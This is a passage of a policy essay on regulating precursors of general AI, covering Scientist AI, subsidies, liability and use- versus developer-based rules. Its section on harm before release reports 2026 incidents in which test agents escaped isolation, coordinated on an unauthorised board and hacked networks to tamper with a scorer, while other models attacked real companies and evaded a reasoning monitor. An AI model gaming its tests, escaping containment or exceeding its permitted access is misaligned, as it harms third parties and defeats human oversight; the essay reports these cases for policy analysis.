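Drexler's report was a conceptual analysis without experiments, so the nearest evidence comes from commercial products. Developers have partly moved away from specialised components, since one language model can now translate, program and summarise medical papers. But a customer can still use such a model as a service, by giving it one task and ending the session when the task is done.

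### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and answer questions about it without taking actions or trying to please people. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Its main proposed uses are helping human scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people build superintelligent AI more safely. The last use would make Scientist AI a deliberate precursor of superintelligence.

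*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, software would label most text as somebody's claim instead of as fact. For instance, the data would record that a company called its drug safe on a certain date, and the system would have to estimate whether the drug was safe. The system is meant to treat human goals and opinions as evidence about people, without adopting them.

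Developers would then train a "Predictor" to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. They would never reward it for what happened after someone used its answers, so training would not encourage it to distort its answers to influence events. Separate software that people could inspect would turn the predictions into plans and actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of such software proposing to install a patch, and recommends combining the Predictor's assessment with other, partly independent controls.

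The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer or takes an action with the probability if it does not. The system abstains when

log-odds(harm if it acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and α is the largest increase in log-odds that the operators will accept. If acting would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold and the log-odds by about 2.3, so an α of 1 would block the action.

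Bengio and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They reason that the guardrail would fail to stop a disaster only if the Predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. In a simplified example, if a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be 10^-20. Errors with a common cause would be far more likely to occur together. The training method is meant to remove one such cause, a hidden goal that the errors would serve.

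The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data, or people misusing accurate predictions. The design it concerns is also not fully specified, because the paper gives requirements for the labelling software but no finished algorithm. Someone could also still use the Predictor as part of an agent.

Public funding for Scientist AI is growing. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*, Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada.

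The ministers gave reasons beyond safety for the funding. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned good jobs, and both governments spoke of technological sovereignty. These motives may protect the funding from budget cuts, but they could also create pressure to build a product that competes with commercial agents.

### Mathematical guarantees

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper co-written that year by the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, describes a similar approach. Engineers first build a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings, then write a precise statement of what must never happen. Finally, a verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions satisfy this statement in every situation the model allows, or that the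 probability of a violation is below a set limit.

For example, Britain's electricity grid must normally keep its frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Engineers could model power stations, demand and likely faults, and then require a proof that an AI controller keeps the frequency within those limits. Unlike tests, which cover only the situations that engineers try, a proof covers everything in the model. But the proof offers no protection against a storm or cyberattack that the model leaves out.

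Proofs of this kind have been laborious. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years for roughly 9,000 lines of code. AI can now write much of such a proof, which makes the approach far more practical. But the programme would also rely on advanced AI to help build the models and proofs, so it may increase demand for the general systems it is meant to make safe.

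Guarantees suit narrow AI best because they depend on defining exactly what the system should do. Engineers can define a safe frequency for a power grid, for example, but nobody can completely define good advice. A developer who wanted a full guarantee would therefore have a reason to limit what the product does.

### What legal support changes for a developer

Suppose a company wants to sell AI that repairs security flaws in hospital software. It could build an autonomous agent that finds flaws and installs patches, with an expected profit of $100 million. Or it could build a system that only proposes patches, estimates their risks and waits for an engineer's approval. The second design costs more to run and has an expected profit of $80 million. Without legal intervention, the company has an incentive to choose the agent, because it expects to make $20 million more. These figures are invented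 to show how each legal tool affects the choice.

#### Grants and prizes

A grant of just over $20 million for the supervised design would make it the better choice. The company would get the money early, which would help small developers most. But it could use what it learned to build the agent later, unless the grant's terms forbade that. The government might also pay for work that the company would have done anyway.

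A prize pays a company only if it succeeds. If a company has a 40% chance of winning $50 million, the prize is worth $20 million on average, but the company must first find the money to develop the product. McGinnis's objection to prizes applies to a vague goal like friendly AI, but it is weaker for a narrow goal, such as a guardrail that blocks 99% of the harmful patches in a secret test set and almost none of the good ones.

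#### Public procurement

Procurement can change which design is more profitable. If public hospitals would account for $30 million of the profit on either design, and they agree to buy only supervised systems, the agent's expected profit falls to $70 million. The supervised design is then more profitable without any subsidy. The government also learns how well the supervised design works in practice.

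Buyers can favour qualities other than safety. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes two conflicting policies at the US Defense Department. Congress told the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 120 days to revise its purchasing rules to allow rapid adoption of the most advanced models. If buyers reward early delivery more than careful design, companies have another reason to build agents.

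#### Safe harbours and faster approval

A safe harbour reduces the damages a developer expects to pay. Assume that either design has a 5% chance of causing $400 million of harm, and that the profits above exclude liability. Strict liability would cost the company $20 million on average. If a safe harbour required victims of the supervised design to prove fault, and they could do so in only half the cases, the cost would fall to $10 million, closing half the gap. This costs the government nothing, but victims who cannot prove fault bear their own losses. A safe harbour from strict liability also has no effect where victims already have to prove fault.

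Faster approval brings in revenue sooner. If the supervised design reached the market three months earlier and earned $7 million in each extra month, it would gain $21 million, just enough to change the decision. Regulators can offer this incentive only where the law requires approval, as it does for many medical devices. The charters in the Sanders bill would let them offer it for advanced AI. They should speed up approval by reviewing safer designs first, since skipping tests would undermine the reason for favouring those designs.

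All these tools need a legal definition of the favoured design. A company could qualify with a system that waits for approval and then let customers turn off the approval step. The benefit should therefore depend on how the finished product operates, and the company should lose it if the product changes.

### Human feedback as a test case

The best-known safety method that also made AI more profitable is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict the answers, and the AI trained on those predictions. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

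OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, trained the same way, came out that November and quickly attracted a huge audience. Its success drew investment into general-purpose AI across the industry.

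On a favourable reading, this is how differential development should work. The method made models more likely to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and companies adopted it without being legally required to because customers liked the results. Christiano argued in a 2023 essay that the method had probably not accelerated AI by much, since developers could have made useful chatbots in other ways, such as by training models to imitate good answers. Researchers also needed to try basic methods before they could work on harder safety problems.

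Critics think the method helped start a commercial race while leaving the deeper problem unsolved. Bengio and colleagues argue that it makes the problem worse by rewarding answers for their effect on the people who judge them. A model can learn to influence its judges instead of answering truthfully. A familiar example is flattery, which can hurt vulnerable users when a model endorses their dangerous beliefs or plans.

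The disagreement depends largely on how soon a similar product would have appeared without human feedback. If another company would have released one within months, little time was lost. If it would have taken years, the method may have sped up the arrival of general AI more than it advanced safety. Nobody can test which would have happened, but the critics have a stronger case about flattery because developers can observe it directly.

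A grant panel in 2017 would have had good reason to classify work on training AI with human feedback as safety research, and it could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT. But once human feedback made products more attractive, companies had a strong incentive to pay for it themselves. This suggests that public grants add more when they support safety methods that companies have little commercial reason to develop, such as independent tests for hidden goals. Those methods are also less likely to start a race between companies.

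Scientist AI does only moderately well by this standard. Companies may underinvest in a guardrail designed to block their agents' actions, so public funding for it makes sense. But a Predictor that greatly accelerated science would be commercially valuable, and AI companies could use it in their own research. Canada and Germany could reduce this risk by funding the guardrail first and requiring a separate review before LawZero releases a powerful research system.

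### Encouraging general AI itself

Governments can also prepare for general AI or promote it directly. Congress did the former in December 2025, when *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, ordered the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which an earlier bill, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), had called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

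The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling systems that approach or achieve AGI, and study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. It must also forecast technologies that could lead to AGI, including AI agents, brain-inspired computing and new chip designs. Congress asked the military to study these precursors but did not restrict any of them. The law requires attention to human override and misuse as well as adoption, so it is more than a programme for building AGI.

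ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, supports the committee in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, arguing that future risks require planning today. But the committee's powers are modest. Basumallik and colleagues note that it has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether it existed. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

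RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) discusses a far more ambitious idea, a government effort to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, said this would make sense if keeping the American lead were the only goal, but that it might provoke a destabilising race with China.

President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, but without a project of that kind. He made the promise in a September 2026 speech to the United Nations and added that the government would "not rein it in", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He also said that "we have to be careful" and rejected international control. It is unclear whether he meant AI that surpasses people, because he was announcing "super intelligence" as the government's new name for all AI. His reason was that "artificial"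 made the technology sound fake.

A week later he signed an order making the change, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A federal document about "super intelligence" could now be about a spam filter, so a future statute that restricts superintelligence will need its own definition of the term to avoid confusion.

The administration has encouraged AI development alongside voluntary safeguards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but companies face no legal penalty for abandoning them. He then created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to keep the United States ahead.

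Supporters of this policy emphasise prosperity and security. Financial Express' *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'* reports that Trump has said AI might account for as much as 25% of US GDP, and cites an estimate that technology investment produced more than a third of American growth in the second quarter of 2026. David Sacks argues that a pause would let China take the lead. The Pentagon's chief digital officer, Cameron Stanley, calls a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and says up to two million people a week use the department's AI platform.

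There is also a safety argument for speed. *AI acceleration* summarises a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of extinction, because society spends less time in dangerous stages of development. The argument works best for risks that build up over time, such as the risk from living for decades with nuclear weapons and poor defences. It is weaker if the main danger is the step to superintelligence, since hurrying would leave less time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats AI as this second kind of risk and concludes that an extra year of delay might help, but a delay of centuries would probably be unwise.

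Policies that encourage AI in general do little to change which kind companies build. If government policy added $50 million to the profit from each hospital product, the autonomous agent would still be $20 million more profitable.

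## Regulating uses and companies instead of precursors

Bans, research controls, limits on computing power and subsidies all require officials to judge a technology before anyone knows what it will lead to. Many critics think officials should not try. Some would regulate what people do with AI, and others would regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. Neither approach would require legislators to predict which precursors lead to general AI.

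### The case for regulating uses

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued in TIME that the bill was wrong to regulate models rather than their applications. He compared models to electric motors. A motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot control which, so he thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. In a statement for the US Senate, he added that legislators know what they want from a particular application, such as safe medical devices or fair underwriting software, and can write rules accordingly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

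The comparison with motors works well for chips and general-purpose models, which people use mostly for harmless things. It works less well for recursive self-improvement, because a motor cannot design a better motor.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give a more detailed argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link. The text of such an email is often ordinary, and the harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attacks arrive, for instance in email filters.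 They add that the argument is weaker for accidents. This limit is important because the main fear about superintelligence is that it would act against everyone's wishes, including its developer's.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to law. One model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and each use raises different problems. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. Rules based on those features cover many uses but do little to address any particular harm.

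Such rules also encourage people to switch methods. The EU's law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, in which scientists insert or alter particular genes. Seed companies turned to causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals, which can produce equally marketable crops with comparable or greater risks. A ban on one way of training AI could have the same effect.

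Wang and colleagues do not rule out all technical rules. They would accept one if rules about uses were impractical, if the danger was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweighed the harm. They think the risk of catastrophe from general-purpose AI, including loss of control, may justify acting in advance. They therefore disagree with supporters of precursor regulation partly about how plausible a catastrophe has to be before the law restricts a technology to prevent it.

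### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence is insufficient. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, as a speculative risk. By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle the question. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

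They also oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. If most products depend on a few models, a flaw in one of them exposes everybody, as when computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A defence that relies on keeping AI scarce also fails as soon as someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that restrictions delay wide access to similar abilities by a few months at most.

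Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could reward people who report software flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help hospitals and power companies test their own systems. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to the systems being tested.

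These measures would be useful even if general AI never arrived, and they don't depend on choosing the right precursor. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to adopt them, because doing so takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They also acknowledge that one measure they favour, making powerful models widely available, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would be difficult once people had downloaded the models.

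Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate applications within a country but much harder to regulate the development of leading models worldwide, partly because governments cannot easily verify compliance.

### What the EU's list of uses missed

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly regulated uses, but the European Union changed it before adoption. The draft banned a few practices and imposed duties on systems intended for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer could have sold it without meeting those duties.

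ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The final version, adopted in 2024, has separate duties for general-purpose models. Its definition of these models, which Wang and colleagues quote, covers those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the developer sells them. Stricter duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that resembles what American policymakers call frontier models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

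A software company might turn a general assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 design, the company would have had to check the quality of the training data and document how the system worked, although it could neither see the data nor change the underlying model. Partly for this reason, the final Act requires the model's developer to give technical information to companies that build on it.

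Regulating a list of uses also does little to stop people who hide what they are doing. A recruitment company can file an assessment, but someone planning a cyberattack will not. Duties on the developer can reduce that danger before the attacker gets access to the model.

The new duties still depend heavily on release. The Act's definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research would have a strong argument that the duties did not apply.

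Legislators could respond by adding automated AI research to the list of high-risk uses. But the user would then be the developer, working inside its own laboratory, and the rule would restrict a precursor of general AI even though it was written as a rule about uses.

### Regulating the largest developers

Entity-based regulation gives companies duties based on characteristics of the company rather than of a particular model or use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes it for the largest AI developers. It rejects use-based rules for the most advanced AI partly because such rules can be very burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans or healthcare. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have had to write both documents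 before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm is used to choose who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on financial regulation. Regulators supervise a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. Drug regulators can approve each drug separately, since a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and one compromised system can affect others.

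Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning comparable to or better than a typical person's, would count.

#### How it avoids choosing a technology

A spending threshold would still have covered OpenAI when it changed its training method in 2024. That year it released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so SB 1047 would probably not have covered it.

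Supervising the company can also address dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might combine a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot. Regulators could require regular reports on new capabilities across the company, without anyone having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

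A spending threshold also gives companies better incentives than a trigger based on dangerous abilities. If discovering such an ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. Testing its models less would not help a company avoid a spending threshold.

#### What it misses

The most serious gap is smaller developers. At the chip rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A company could do several such runs a year and still spend less than $1 billion, and the runs will get cheaper as methods improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and say they have no very good answer to that. They suggest large investments in resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

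Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

The sample law also singles out a technology to some extent. It refers particularly to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" trained on large and varied data. A company that spent $2 billion on emulating a human brain could argue that its work fell outside this definition, even if it was the first to build general AI. Legislators could fix this by dropping the reference to methods and data and relying on the aim of the research.

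Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open the larger question of what the covered companies would have to do. They mention options ranging from publishing information to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants. If the duties included a limit on automated AI research, legislators would have to judge precursors after all.

American states have started with the lighter options. Three have enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, and California's SB 53 reserves some duties for companies with high revenue. But ARI objects that no law yet requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would legally bind all leading developers, and companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then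 to federal court.

### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argued that many proposed policies ignore the technical realities of building powerful AI. Product rules usually take effect when a company sells something, but a sufficiently capable system could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that this had happened.

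#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. Many copies of it worked as agents, each on a computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents still left messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

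METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

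The attack was pointless even by that standard, because OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, while others recognised that it was probably unauthorised and carried on.

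OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it might be the last such warning people get.

#### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three it found. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

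Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

In July, Anthropic judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. It changed its assessment in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. In these reruns, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company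 found no sign that any of the models had tried to conceal their actions or had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task.

A misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

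Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

A law that regulated only customers' uses would not have covered these incidents, because they happened during work by the developers or their testers. The incidents are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on early tests to reveal bad behaviour before a system can do much damage. The tests did reveal bad behaviour, but they involved outside organisations that had not agreed to take part.

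### Were these ordinary security failures?

One reply is that the companies were careless and the law already has remedies for carelessness. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* takes this view of OpenAI's case. WeLiveSecurity, another cybersecurity publication, blames people for failing to control the agents.

The companies' findings support much of this. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not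 understand how serious this was.

Under the law of negligence, a company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others, and pay damages if it does not. This law is better suited to harm from a developer's own tests than to harm from customers' misuse. Wang and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose products liable for harm they could not foresee, and that telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. A developer that runs its own agents cannot blame a customer, and since the summer of 2026 every developer has known that an agent can escape from a test. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

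The investigations also provide evidence on whether safety is a property of a model. In a test based on the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because only the model's surroundings had changed. But when Anthropic put several models in the same simulated situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two findings fit the view in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it.

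Resilience had mixed success. The software repository's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but neither of the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

Reasonable care would not have prevented every incident. OpenAI had tested its isolated computers, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Courts also award damages only after the harm, which would be too late if a loss of control were irreversible.

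Entity-based regulation could improve on negligence law here by requiring secure test systems and continuous monitoring before an accident. It would apply to internal research models, and regulators would not need to know how they were trained. But the law would have to make large developers responsible for their contractors. Irregular, the specialist company that built the environments in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, would fall far below a $1 billion threshold.

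The 2026 incidents are therefore strong evidence for regulating developers before release, but weaker evidence for banning precursors, because better isolation and monitoring would probably have stopped most of the damage. But if even a careful company could not contain the next, more capable generation of agents, the only adequate precaution would be not to build them, and a regulator would again have to decide which precursors to restrict.

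## Can anyone tell which lines of research lead to general AI?

Supporters of restrictions on precursors assume that somebody can recognise the important ones in time. Researchers have been guessing at the route to general AI for decades, and some of their guesses are now old enough to check. The fairest check uses what people wrote at the time, because almost any invention looks predictable afterwards.

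### What people expected in 2017 and 2018

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to identify every active project that aimed to build general AI, and found 45. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort to simulate the brain on computers. Most of the others were much smaller. Many worked on cognitive architectures, programs that imitate the overall structure of human thought, with separate parts for functions such as memory, perception and planning. One of these, Soar, dated from 1981.

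*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise and found 72 projects. Two of the four largest were brain simulations. The list also included Cyc, begun in 1984, whose staff had spent decades writing common-sense facts by hand.

What people build is only indirect evidence of what they think will work. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) addressed the question more directly in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They admitted that "we can only guess at the technology", but much of the theory they reviewed described general AI as an agent that could achieve its goals in many different environments. Their examples of existing AI were programs that played Atari games and Go or drove cars, and they took AlphaZero's success at several board games as a sign of growing generality. That conception of an agent suits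 reinforcement learning, which Haney described that year as the favourite of many scholars.

The review also discussed brain emulation, or copying a biological brain in software. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used it to predict general AI by about 2029. The review also covered Jilk's 2017 argument that general AI would need to handle concepts and language to use human knowledge, so systems that could do this would show that general AI was near. Three weeks after the date on the review, OpenAI published its first GPT model, which had learned by predicting the next word in thousands of books.

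A regulator who relied on these documents would have done better at picking organisations than methods. DeepMind and OpenAI later built two of the leading families of language models, although in 2017 both were best known for reinforcement learning. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing general AI. This record gives some support to the proposal to regulate the largest developers, since their staff and money were a better guide than their techniques.

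But even the organisations were hard to track. By 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues knew of 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so Baum's list of 45 had omitted more than a third of them. Six of the omitted projects had no public presence in 2017.

The most important omission was Google Brain, one of the research groups that invented the transformer. It was not among Baum's 45 projects, and in 2020, three years after the invention, Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded it as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". They sensibly left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless those groups said they were trying to build general AI, because there were far too many to survey one by one. A regulator would need a similar rule to keep the work manageable, and could easily make the same mistake.

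### What happened instead

Today's most general systems rely on several inventions made for other purposes. Nvidia and its competitors, for example, designed graphics chips for video games. Drawing a scene requires doing the same simple calculation for a huge number of points at once, and training a neural network requires very similar work. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two gaming cards and won a major competition by a wide margin. Other researchers quickly adopted the same hardware. A government looking for precursors of general AI in the 1990s would have had little reason to inspect the games industry.

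In 2020, few people recognized how important chips were, although the evidence was already in print. Two years earlier, Everitt and colleagues had cited an estimate that the computing power available for AI was doubling every three to four months. Yet Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers could build general AI anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources". GPT-3, which OpenAI published that year, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A single H100 chip, at the speed assumed earlier for Llama, would need 25 years for that.

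#### The transformer

The transformer began as a translation system. Its inventors, most of whom worked at Google, described it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier translation networks typically read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words together, so many processors can work on the same text at once, and it learns how strongly each word bears on the others. The inventors tested it on translating English into German and French, and on grammatical analysis. They also planned to extend it to images, sound and video, so they expected it to be widely useful, but they did not present it as a step towards general AI.

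A review board of the kind Yampolskiy and Fox proposed would have asked whether the original Transformer project stayed within a limited domain, and translation is a limited domain. The largest version trained for three and a half days on eight chips and took about 2 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/400 of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. An inspector who tested the finished system for dangerous abilities would have found only that it translated well.

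The invention mattered for general AI because another group, OpenAI, trained transformers to predict text, made them larger, and found that they could do tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them. OpenAI researchers had seen a hint of this in April 2017, when they trained an older kind of network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. A single unit inside the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although they had not trained it to do so. So a specialist could have suspected, before Baum's survey came out, that a network learns more than spelling from predicting text. But AI research produces many intriguing results each year, and most lead nowhere.

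#### The return of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning came back once language models existed. Developers used it with human feedback to turn language models into chatbots, and then to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. For an experimental version of R1, DeepSeek took a model trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers, without first training it on worked examples. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

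Researchers who favoured reinforcement learning in 2018 had identified one part of the eventual route, but many expected agents to learn mainly from games and simulated worlds. The method proved far more general when developers applied it to models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

A ban on reinforcement learning in 2018 would not have affected GPT-3, but it would have hindered ChatGPT and stopped the reasoning models, at least in the form they took. It might have slowed progress considerably, though for a reason its drafters could not have foreseen. Early guesses about precursors can be useful even if they are incomplete, but nobody in 2018 could have predicted when such a ban would start to slow progress or by how much.

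### Mapping the milestones

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic way to anticipate progress in AI. They called early warning signs "canaries", after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air.

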